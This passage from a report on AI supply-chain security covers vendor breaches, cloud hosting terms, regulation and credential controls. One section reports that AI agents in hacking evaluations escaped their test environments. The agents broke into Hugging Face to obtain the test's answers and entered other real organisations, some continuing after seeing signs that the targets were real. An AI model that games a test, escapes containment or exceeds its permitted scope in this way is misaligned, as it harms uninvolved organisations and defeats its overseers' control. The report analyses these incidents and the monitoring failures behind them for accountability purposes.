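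Many owners may not know that their keys are in the stolen data, and nobody can warn owners the files do not identify. Even owners who know of a leak may not cancel their keys promptly. LiteLLM knew in May that its master key had been public and had marked it for cancellation, but the key still worked in October. If credentials expired after a few minutes or hours, nobody would have to remember to cancel them, though a thief who tested them quickly could still use them before they expired.

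## Breaches involving model developers' own contractors and partners

The malicious versions of LiteLLM and TanStack reached companies that had installed the software. Model developers also give some of their data, or access to their models, to outside firms they hire to measure website traffic, help with training and test new models.

### OpenAI's analytics vendor

OpenAI used Mixpanel, a web analytics company, to track how people used the site where programmers manage their API accounts. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel found that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

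The stolen data could include customers' names, email addresses, rough locations, browsers and account numbers. According to OpenAI, it contained no prompts, passwords, API keys or payment details, so the damage was limited. But the thief got the email addresses of people likely to hold OpenAI keys, and OpenAI warned them to watch for convincing fake messages. A thief could use the keys stored with Fireworks immediately, but with Mixpanel's data would first have to trick someone into handing over a key.

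OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its vendors and raised the standards they had to meet. On 19 December, it corrected its announcement, which had mentioned only API users. The data also covered some ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or logged in to the API site. OpenAI says it had already notified these users along with everyone else.

### Reported access to a restricted model

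In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The group included Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*. Bloomberg soon reported that outsiders were also using the model.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It also said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to EM360Tech. Anthropic did not confirm in either statement that outsiders had used the model.

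The other details are claims from Bloomberg's report. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) repeats the claim that the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the release. Fortune (2026) adds that one member reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used information stolen earlier from Mercor, an AI training start-up, to guess where to find the model. Bloomberg also reported that the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. In Tom's Hardware's version, a contractor's employee got in first and then let colleagues use the model. These outlets were largely repeating Bloomberg, so their agreement adds little evidence.

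If Bloomberg was right, the group combined failures at two outside firms, using the leak at Mercor to help find the model and the contractor's access to help get in. Anthropic could stop outsiders from using a model on its own service, and none of these reports suggests that the group copied the model's weights, which Anthropic could not have recalled.

When a developer restricts access to a model on safety grounds, one careless party with access can defeat the restriction. Suppose 50 organisations can use the model, and each has an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year. The chance that at least one does is 39%. If 49 of them cut their risk to 0.1% but the last had a risk of 20%, the chance would still be 24%. In the shared-vendor calculation, using separate vendors made a simultaneous breach less likely. Here one failure is enough, so each additional organisation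 weakens the restriction. A developer's promise in its safety framework to protect a dangerous model therefore also depends on its contractors' staff.

Some partners also get a more dangerous version of a model than the public does. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says that partners with access to a later model, Mythos 5, use it without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing security practices for those partners.

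### A test at OpenAI that became a breach at Hugging Face

A developer's mistake can also harm a company that has no part in its work. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It did not know whose model ran the agents.

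Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been running on its models. It had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test's answers. They got out of OpenAI's test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the models had also used four accounts at four other services.

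During the investigation, Hugging Face first asked commercial models to analyse the attack records, but the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used an open model on its own machines instead. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders wider access to its models.

### One testing firm and four developers

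OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic found that Claude models had also broken into real organisations, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Those tests took place in environments built by Irregular, a start-up that several developers hire to measure how well their models can hack. Irregular gives a model a fictional company to attack and a secret to find. Developers turn off some of the usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability, so the tests are safe only if the model cannot reach real systems. In some tests meant to be offline, the machines had internet access. The models broke into real systems while working on their assigned exercises, and some continued after seeing signs that the targets were real.

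| Developer | Outside organisations entered | How the developer found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three, plus an unstated number in a fourth incident | Its own searches in July and August | 30 July; fourth incident in September |
| OpenAI | One website | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | One | Irregular told it in late July | 5 August |
| Google | Three | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report |

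The timing for Meta is based on Irregular's statement that it told all the affected developers in late July, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Meta did not name its model, but The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026).

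Adding up the table could count the same victim more than once. Irregular's fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that several models attacked the real company's website. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe an attack that resulted from a matching name. Each developer could see only its own model's tests, while Irregular could see that several customers' models had attacked the same website.

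Some news reports confuse these incidents with the attack on Hugging Face. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) places Irregular at the centre of that attack, but OpenAI says the attack came from an internal test. OpenAI's statement of 4 August (2026) describes the incident at Irregular as separate. The headline of Ofonagoro's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) is therefore correct about the website that an OpenAI model attacked during Irregular's test, but not about Hugging Face.

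### Who set up the tests

*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a CNN report, according to which Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic also mentioned a misconfiguration, but attributed it to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Anthropic's wording suggests that neither company had checked what the other expected, whereas a misconfiguration alone could be one company's mistake. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but Irregular's machines allowed it. This was a policy gap, and Anthropic accepts that checking the connections before the tests would have helped.

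Irregular says some tests need internet access to be realistic, and has promised to agree on each test's setup more clearly with its customers. It also says it normally checks whether a fictional company's name is already in use, but missed this one because the real website was little known. It adds that new websites can appear after a test is designed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, objects that these are different causes and that Irregular does not say which one applied. Checking names again before every test would catch new websites, but would not help much if the original check was poor.

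Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* reports that a spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same" issue as Anthropic's. But Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. All three involved unintended internet access, so changing the fictional company's name would have removed only one of the causes.

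### Who watched the tests

Anthropic admits it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the settings of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Its first search found six harmful runs among 141,006. Someone who read a random 1% of those records would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six.

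Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also says monitoring software has difficulty distinguishing a permitted attack from a real one. That explanation is reasonable for tests that need the internet, but in a test meant to be offline, any outside connection is a sign of trouble, so an alert could be triggered by the connection itself, whatever the model was trying to do.

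The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in a test that began on 25 July, for which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to OpenAI, the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute later identified 19 events, two of which involved an OpenAI model. By comparison, Google did not hear until late July that Irregular's tests of Gemini had gone wrong in May.

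Anthropic took even longer to find its fourth incident, which happened in January. Its July search missed the records, and it found them in August while gathering material for an outside review. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### Who told the victims

Anthropic notified the three organisations identified in its first search on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions, and three days later it was still trying to contact the third. Irregular says it made sure the affected parties were told.

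Google made sure that its three victims knew. It told The Guardian, whose report The Irish Times carried, that it saw no need for a public announcement because the model had done no damage. A spokesperson said that Google had also notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. But publicly disclosing even a harmless incident can give other companies a reason to look for harmful ones. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had announced the attack on Hugging Face, and Irregular warned OpenAI about its own tests two days after hearing from Anthropic.

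### Responsibility after the tests

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September, it said it had relied too heavily on the models' own explanations and now thought their judgement was also at fault. This shifts some of the responsibility from Irregular to Anthropic, which trained the models.

A US Senate letter to Meta, published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), also treats the developer as responsible for more than choosing a tester. It acknowledges Irregular's mistake but questions Meta's containment, monitoring and process for approving tests with reduced safeguards.

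Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them with stricter conditions for testers.

Anthropic has also given more access to METR, another outside organisation. It agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents, with broad access to test records and permission for employees to share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. This lets METR check more of Anthropic's claims, but also makes METR a more valuable target. In May, attackers had already probed METR's public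 systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) says the attempt failed. It considered this attempt and the March theft of its API key near misses, and increased its spending on security.

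## What contracts and laws require of each party

A company that buys Claude through a cloud host accepts terms from both the host and Anthropic. The insurer in the earlier example might never see either set of terms, because the customer is the software firm that built its claims assistant.

### One model on four sets of terms

The table shows how the terms for one model, Claude Fable 5, compared in November 2026.

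| | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google's Vertex AI | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Anthropic |
| Who may review prompts | Anthropic | AWS | Google and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| How long prompts are kept | 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 30 days |
| Who watches for misuse | Anthropic | AWS | Google and Anthropic | Anthropic |
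| Who can suspend the customer | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Foundry guide is silent |
| Who reports a breach of personal data to the customer | Anthropic, within 48 hours | AWS, "without undue delay" where EU law applies | Google, as for AWS; Anthropic, within 48 hours, for data it holds | Anthropic, within 48 hours |

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* sets the 30-day rule for Fable, Mythos and future models of similar ability, on every platform that offers them. Older Claude models are exempt. AWS, for example, never stores prompts sent to Claude Opus 4.8 for review, even if the customer's settings would allow it.

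Anthropic itself runs the Claude service on Foundry. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can have some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models run on Azure, but Fable runs only on Anthropic's infrastructure. A company that requires its text to stay on Azure can therefore use Claude Opus 5.5 on Foundry, but not Fable.

When Claude runs on Azure, any text Anthropic retains is also stored on Azure, including text its safety systems have flagged for review. Anthropic stores only operational data elsewhere, such as billing records and the scores its safety filters produce. In July, InfoQ reported that flagged text could leave Azure. Anthropic may have changed its practice since then, or both accounts could be right, because a reviewer in another country could read text that is still stored on Azure. European companies can't solve this by choosing a European zone, because Foundry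 offers Claude only with worldwide or US processing.

An answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site says that Microsoft's documentation does not specify what Anthropic keeps or for how long, and refers customers to Anthropic's terms. But Microsoft processes the text for models that it hosts itself in the same catalogue, so the company in charge of a customer's data can depend on which model the customer uses.

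The terms also change quickly, so a customer that checks them only once can miss changes to who can read its prompts. At the start of June 2026, AWS described its checks for misuse on Bedrock as fully automated, with no human access to prompts or answers. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that to use Fable 5, released on 9 June, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* objected that this removed the main reason to buy Claude from AWS instead of from Anthropic. By November, AWS had taken over the reviews and stopped sharing the text with Anthropic.

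### Three policy gaps

The first gap is that Anthropic receives Fable 5 prompts from Google's customers but not from AWS's. Google Cloud states that customers must agree to share this data with Anthropic before using the model. Suppose the insurer has approved Fable 5 on condition that Anthropic never sees claims files, and the software firm uses Bedrock through a gateway that switches to Vertex AI whenever Bedrock is slow. After a switch, Anthropic receives some of the claims, although the answers look the same.

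The developer wants to see many requests because a single request for help with a computer attack may look harmless, and a pattern is easier to notice across many. The insurer wants fewer companies to hold its customers' medical details because each copy is another one that thieves could steal. AWS's present arrangement partly satisfies both, since someone reviews the text but the developer doesn't receive it. But Anthropic then depends on AWS to notice misuse, and AWS can't see what the same person is doing through Google.

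An engineer could also accept Google's terms without the insurer's lawyers knowing. Google asks for consent once per project, and any user with a particular permission can give it. Administrators have this permission by default. The person who consents must confirm they have authority to bind the company. Google suggests that companies restrict the permission or block the models entirely.

The second gap concerns OpenAI's closed models. AWS keeps only flagged traffic, while Google keeps all prompts and responses for the GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. Both keep the text for up to 30 days. An intruder who reached the stored text could find every recent conversation at Google, but only the suspicious ones at AWS. Google's full record is more useful to investigators who learn later what to look for.

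Some customers encrypt their cloud data with keys they control, so that they can make it unreadable by withdrawing the keys. Google does not protect its misuse logs with those keys, so withdrawing them in an emergency would leave up to 30 days of conversations readable.

The third gap is between promises to store nothing and the exceptions to them. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow Anthropic to keep and review everything customers send to "Covered Models", and override any earlier promise of zero retention. The clause also applies to customers who reach these models through a cloud host, so it permits Anthropic to do something that AWS says does not happen on Bedrock. Bedrock customers are protected more by AWS's current practice, which AWS can change, than by their contract with Anthropic.

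AWS has a similar leftover setting. Customers who agreed in June to share their text with Anthropic may still have it switched on. AWS says it does not use this permission and advises customers to move to the newer setting. If sharing resumed, these customers would already have consented.

AWS exempts customers in the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme from data retention for Fable until 31 December 2026. After that, it will keep their traffic for up to 30 days, as it does for other customers, although it plans to let them hold it in their own storage under their own encryption keys. The insurer's approval of the service might not mention when the exemption ends.

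The region where retained text is stored can also change without anyone noticing. If a customer lets Bedrock send requests to whichever region has capacity, AWS stores the retained text in the region that processed the request. Google stores retained text in the region the customer chose.

### Losing access because of someone else

AWS and Google both ask a customer for an explanation when they suspect misuse, and can suspend a customer who doesn't respond. AWS sends its questions to the email address on the account. If the software firm serves sixty insurers from one account and nobody reads that inbox, one person's misuse could shut down the claims assistant at all sixty. Google can also suspend access to its other cloud services, which might host the firm's website and databases.

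These powers are useful against the resellers described earlier, but they make the account holder responsible for people it may not be able to identify. An insurer has no contract with AWS, so it has no right to explain that its own staff did nothing wrong.

### What a 48-hour promise covers

Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) commits the company to notifying customers of a security breach within 48 hours of becoming aware of it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that processes personal data for another to notify that customer "without undue delay", but sets no number of hours. The customer then has 72 hours to tell the regulator.

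Anthropic's promise covers only breaches of its own security that affect personal data customers have submitted. The clause would not apply if thieves took only source code or an API key. Yet attackers did much of the damage in October 2026 with stolen keys. Even for personal data, a warning within 48 hours can come too late. If Fireworks had warned Uber within that time, thieves could already have taken the drivers' records.

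The delays add up along a chain of companies. Suppose a host, a gateway and the software firm each have 48 hours to warn their own customer. If each uses all of its time, the insurer hears about a breach at the host six days after the host discovered it, without anyone having broken a contract.

Anthropic accepts liability for the companies it hires to process customers' data, within the limits of its main contract. It must tell customers before it adds such a company, and they have 15 days to object. But it takes no responsibility for the cloud marketplaces through which it sells. A customer could therefore hold Anthropic liable for a failure at a cloud company that Anthropic had hired, but a customer who had bought Claude through that company's marketplace would have to pursue the cloud company directly.

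For trial products, Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less. A limit this low removes nearly all the incentive that liability creates in Kunreuther and Heal's game, although a developer would still want to protect its reputation.

### Shared responsibility beyond two companies

Cloud companies have long divided security duties with their customers under a "shared responsibility" model. As Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) explains, the provider secures the machines and the software that divides them among customers, and the customer secures its own data, accounts, settings and applications. The customer's share depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare machine has to secure nearly everything on it, while one that buys a finished application mainly has to manage its users and data.

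The model works reasonably well for two companies that have signed a contract. In the claims assistant, however, the software firm is a customer of the gateway and a provider to the insurer, and the gateway is a customer of the host. Each contract can divide the work sensibly and still leave a task out. The host may expect "the customer", meaning the gateway, to watch for stolen keys. The gateway may expect the same of the software firm, which can't see the gateway's keys.

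The insurer also has no contract with the gateway, so it can't demand an audit, a warning or compensation. It can only ask the software firm to demand these things on its behalf, and the firm may be too small to get them. As in the three-company ring described earlier, agreements between pairs of companies can leave the group as a whole unsafe.

### How the Coalition for Secure AI divides the work

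The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has proposed a way to divide responsibility in longer supply chains. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*, approved on 26 May 2026, splits an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. The framework's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party.

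CoSAI uses a common management scheme in which the accountable party answers for the result and the responsible party does the work. The table lists some of CoSAI's assignments, using this report's names for the parties. "User organisation" means the company whose staff or customers use the system, such as the insurer.

| Component | Accountable | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and access rights | User organisation | Cloud host |
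| Finding AI tools that staff use without approval | User organisation | None named |
| Plugins and connections to data | Integrator | User organisation |
| Security of the integration | Integrator | User organisation |
| Computing infrastructure | Cloud host | None named |
| The model's safety and security systems | Model developer | None named |
| Fine-tuning | Model developer | Integrator |

CoSAI illustrates the approach with a customer-service chatbot that an attacker tricks into revealing personal data from a database. The developer is responsible for how easily the model can be tricked and for documenting that weakness. The host is responsible for keeping customers' processes apart, and the integrator for checking inputs and limiting what the chatbot can reach. The organisation that uses the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data it may see and for having a plan for incidents.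 Investigators can then ask which layer's controls failed instead of looking for one company to blame.

The scheme assigns accountability clearly for some of the breaches in this report. Vercel, for example, would have been accountable for noticing that an employee had connected an unapproved AI product to a work account. The assignment is less clear for the Uber breach because the thief used Fireworks' credentials but Uber owned the storage, so "logins and access rights" could mean either company's controls.

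Fine-tuning is another difficult case, because CoSAI's table makes a model's developer accountable even when an inference provider trains a model with published weights. The developer may not know about the training and has no control over the provider's machines. A separate table gives most duties to customers who run their own models on rented machines, but neither table fits an inference provider's customer well. The framework has no separate role for resellers, and a gateway would have to count as a kind of platform.

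CoSAI also departs from its own rule. It assigns the evidence for the platform layer to both the host and the developer, and it makes the integrator and the supplier of the agent software share accountability for highly autonomous AI agents. This sharing brings back the uncertainty the rule was meant to remove, though some of it may be unavoidable.

The framework has no legal force. CoSAI leaves penalties, liability and repairs to laws and contracts, and tells organisations to make sure their contracts cover them. Under its implementation plan, companies review their suppliers' contracts in the second week and add the agreed division of duties within about two months. A large customer might get a small supplier to accept such changes, but a small software firm is unlikely to get AWS or Anthropic to rewrite their standard terms.

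### European law

The EU's AI Act puts its main security duty on the developer. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A cloud host that only stores a copy of the weights has no duty under this article, so the developer has to secure that copy through its contract with the host.

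Article 53 requires developers to give the companies that build on their models documentation explaining what the models can and can't do, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the model's design, its licence and the technical means of integrating it, but it doesn't have to include news of security breaches.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds deadlines. A developer that signs it agrees to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, such as theft of the weights, within five days. The developer also agrees to give integrators and users a way to report incidents to it. But neither the Act's rules for these models nor the Code requires anyone to warn every integrator.

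The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the Act. The duties in both articles have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

Financial firms have much stronger rights over their suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers banks, most insurers and many other financial companies. These firms remain fully responsible for their obligations when they buy technology. Their contracts must state where the supplier will process data and whether it may use subcontractors, and must require it to help after an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the financial firm and its regulators the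 right to inspect the supplier.

If the insurer in the example were European, it could use DORA to demand terms that the software firm would otherwise have refused. The firm would then have to obtain matching terms from its gateway and host. DORA is the only law described here that is designed to reach down a chain of suppliers, but it does so mainly through contracts, and the insurer's control weakens with each additional company.

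DORA also lets European authorities supervise the most important technology suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. A bank therefore had a supervised company running the model if it used Claude through Bedrock, but not if it bought Claude directly from Anthropic. That difference could matter more to a regulator than anything in Amazon's or Anthropic's terms on data retention.

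### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. A closed model's weights presumably count as unreleased even when the public can use the model, since nobody outside the developer and its hosts can download them.

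Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But an intruder's access to a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a thief quietly copied the weights from a cloud host, this part of the law might never require a report. It also doesn't cover theft of customers' prompts or keys.

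New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law in many respects, but gives large developers less time to report a safety incident, 72 hours. The report goes to the state, so the shorter deadline helps the state respond but doesn't help an integrator that needs to replace its keys.

| Law or code | Who is bound | Does it reach suppliers? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
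| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Developers of general-purpose models; the security duty covers only the most capable | Only through the developer's contracts | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Only through the developer's contracts | Published July 2025 |
| EU DORA | Financial firms, and suppliers that authorities name as critical | Yes, through required contract terms and direct supervision | 17 January 2025 |
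| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | No direct duty | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | No direct duty | 1 January 2027 |

Apart from DORA, these laws focus on the company that trains the model, which makes sense if the main danger is what a stolen or misused model could do. In the breaches described earlier, though, the weak points were mostly gateways, hosting platforms and inference providers. Data protection law applies when they lose personal data, but none of the AI laws in the table requires special protection for a store of other companies' model keys.

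### Whether safety frameworks cover a host's copy

Developers commit to protecting dangerous models in their safety frameworks. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how its more capable models would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic has since replaced that version. The requirement addressed the right problem, because a developer can't inspect the copy that AWS holds. But a duty to document security is weaker than a duty to test it, and the requirement bound only Anthropic, not the host.

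A framework is also a promise about the model, not about customers' data. Anthropic could make sure that AWS guards the weights well while accepting no responsibility for what AWS does with a customer's prompts. A developer's strict security standard therefore may not cover the systems where the host keeps those prompts.

### Evidence after an incident

When a supplier is breached, each customer needs to know how the breach affected it. Sharma argues that a company using an AI system in the EU should treat the supplier's public statement as the start of its evidence and add its own record of how the incident affected its systems. The AI Act calls such a company a deployer, defined as one that uses the system "under its authority". Sharma also says a deployer needs an orderly way to decide whether an attack on a supplier is a serious incident under the Act, but doesn't claim that every such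 attack is one.

After a breach, a deployer often needs facts that only the supplier has. When Fireworks was breached, Notion could not have worked out from its own records which transcripts the intruder had taken. CoSAI's minimum list of evidence would not have told it either. Under that list, cloud hosts should provide an outside audit of their security, a summary of test attacks and their deadlines for handling incidents, while developers should provide documents about the model and its testing. This evidence helps a customer choose a supplier, but it doesn't show whether a particular customer's data was stolen in a given breach.

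Suppliers have reasons not to share everything. In the first days of an incident, the staff who could answer thousands of customers' questions are also trying to remove the intruder. Detailed logs can contain other customers' data, and a description of the flaw could help another attacker before everyone has fixed it. Early findings are also often wrong, as LiteLLM's and Fireworks' were. Anthropic's contract limits the burden of ordinary audits by allowing one a year, usually at the customer's expense. It makes exceptions when there are signs that Anthropic has not complied, and the customer does not pay for an audit in response to a breach.

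This objection is a strong argument against publishing full logs but a weak one against telling each customer about its own exposure. A host can tell a customer which of that customer's keys an intruder could have read, and during what period, without revealing how the intruder got in or anything about other customers. Northflank revealed even less when it warned customers to treat every stored secret as compromised.

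## Controls that limit the spread, and the evidence for them

Technical controls determine how much an intruder can reach before a customer receives the warning or compensation that its contract may provide. Each route between companies needs different controls. The evidence for them comes from measurements, replays of past attacks, single cases and advice. None of it comes from a trial comparing companies that use a control with similar companies that don't.

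### Limits on what a stored key can do

A company that leaves a key with a vendor can narrow the key's permissions, restrict where it works and cap what it can spend.

OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes permissions that can reduce a program's access below its account's normal level but never raise it. An integrator's model key has to reach the model, so a thief can always run up charges with it, but narrow permissions can stop the key from opening anything else. Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access* reports experts' advice to limit each key to the services it requires. It also cites a Reddit user who claimed that a stolen Google Cloud key had run up $82,314 in charges in two days, on an account whose usual bill was $180 a month.

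A network restriction makes a key work only from listed computers. Unit 42 recommends this because a reseller's requests come from other computers. The Fireworks breach suggests that the restriction does little against an intruder inside the vendor's own systems.

Spending caps limit the bill but not the theft of data. Unit 42 warns that thieves with a privileged developer account can remove the cap and turn off alerts and logging. Help Net Security describes a case in which an attacker used a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. A cap is therefore reliable only if the account that can raise it is separate from the accounts that programs use every day. A cap also lets a thief put the claims assistant out of service by using up the budget.

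All this is advice supported by a few cases. Nobody in these sources measured how much money caps or network restrictions had saved.

### How long a stolen key lasts

Short-lived credentials can replace a stored key. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, a program gets a signed statement of its identity from a service its company already uses, such as its cloud host. Anthropic checks the signature, compares the statement with rules the customer has set, and returns a token. It lasts between one minute and one day, with a default of one hour, and the program repeats the exchange before the token expires. Anthropic made this generally available in June 2026 (*Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, 2026). OpenAI offers a similar exchange, and AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work* describes short-term keys that last at most 12 hours.

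Suppose that keys expire after T days and thieves are equally likely to steal a key at any point before then. The time left on a stolen key is equally likely to be anything from zero to T days, so the share of stolen keys that still work t days after the theft is 1 − t/T, or zero once t exceeds T. After four days, about 96% of stolen 90-day keys (1 − 4/90) would still work, but no one-day keys would.

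| Key lifetime | Still valid after 30 minutes | After 4 days | After 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 12 hours | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 day | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| 90 days | Over 99.9% | 96% | 0 |
| No expiry | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is for a key that nobody cancels. In the two cases Wiz tracked, mass use began on days 4 and 7, so keys that expired after one day would have been worthless to the resellers, though nearly all would still have worked when the thief first tested them. Even keys that expire after one hour help only a little against a thief who uses them within minutes.

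The formula also assumes that the thief steals once and leaves. An intruder who stays inside the vendor for a week can copy each new key as it appears. Short key lifetimes then help mainly after the intruder is gone, because the last stolen key soon expires. In the TanStack attack, malicious code took a short-lived token from the memory of the machine building the software and used it immediately.

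Measurements suggest that owners rarely cancel exposed keys themselves. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian rechecked valid keys and passwords it had found in public code. It found that 64% of those from 2022 still worked four years later, and 77% of those from 2025 still worked. With a 90-day limit, the 2022 keys would have expired long before the recheck. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) used nine snapshots of the web to study credentials exposed on websites. The credentials stayed public for 12 months on average, and the number still active fell by only 10% in the first month.

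Keys stolen from programmers' machines seem to stop working sooner. GitGuardian also analysed the secrets stolen in Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages, and SC Media reports that 3,760 of the 33,185 distinct secrets (11%) were still valid when checked. Some of the rest may have been short-lived tokens, but many owners probably knew about the attack and replaced their keys, so the low figure can't be attributed to expiry alone.

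GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked secrets. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that an earlier GitGuardian count depended on what the company's detectors recognised and how they defined a secret, so it was not a census. The same limitation applies to the GitGuardian data cited here. GitGuardian says that it cannot automatically test 46% of critical secrets because of their type.

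It attributes the slow replacement of keys to fear of outages. Automatic renewal removes the need to replace keys by hand, but every program then depends on the identity service being available and trustworthy. Anthropic warns that its tokens are only as secure as the service that confirms the program's identity. The switch can also fail unnoticed, because Anthropic's software uses an old API key without warning if one remains in the program's settings. OpenAI's Codex instead gives priority to the short-lived method once someone has configured it.

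Even a short-term key can be powerful. AWS's short-term keys have all the permissions of whoever created them, so someone who steals an administrator's key can do a lot of damage in 12 hours. AWS also offers long-term Bedrock keys, though it recommends them only for trying out the service. In *A new type of long-lived key on AWS*, Wiz expressed surprise that AWS had introduced them. Since September 2025, administrators have been able to restrict who creates these keys and when they expire, according to AWS (2025).

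Vendors can avoid storing customers' keys by using short-lived signed tokens to prove their identity to customers' systems. Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* describes a trial product, Claude Tag, that works this way. An intruder would find no stored customer key to copy, but could still request tokens if they were able to act as the vendor.

### Permission that employees give to apps

Administrators can control delegated access by blocking new apps from company accounts until someone approves them, and by regularly reviewing permissions and removing those nobody uses. The breach at Vercel is the main evidence for requiring approval.

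Requiring administrators to approve apps can't prevent a breach at an approved app, and it may push staff towards personal accounts, which the company can't see. An administrator with hundreds of requests may also approve them without much thought. Approving a narrower permission, such as access to one folder instead of the whole drive, would limit the damage if the app were later breached. Reviews of existing permissions catch forgotten ones but not the theft of a token in daily use.

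The evidence consists of a few cases and some advice, such as OpenAI's recommendation to remove unused access rules. None of these sources compares breaches at companies that require approval with breaches at companies that don't.

### Software packages and model files

A company that pins a version installs only the exact release it has checked, ideally identified by its fingerprint. Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official image in March 2026. But a pinned program misses security fixes until someone updates it, and the update may be malicious.

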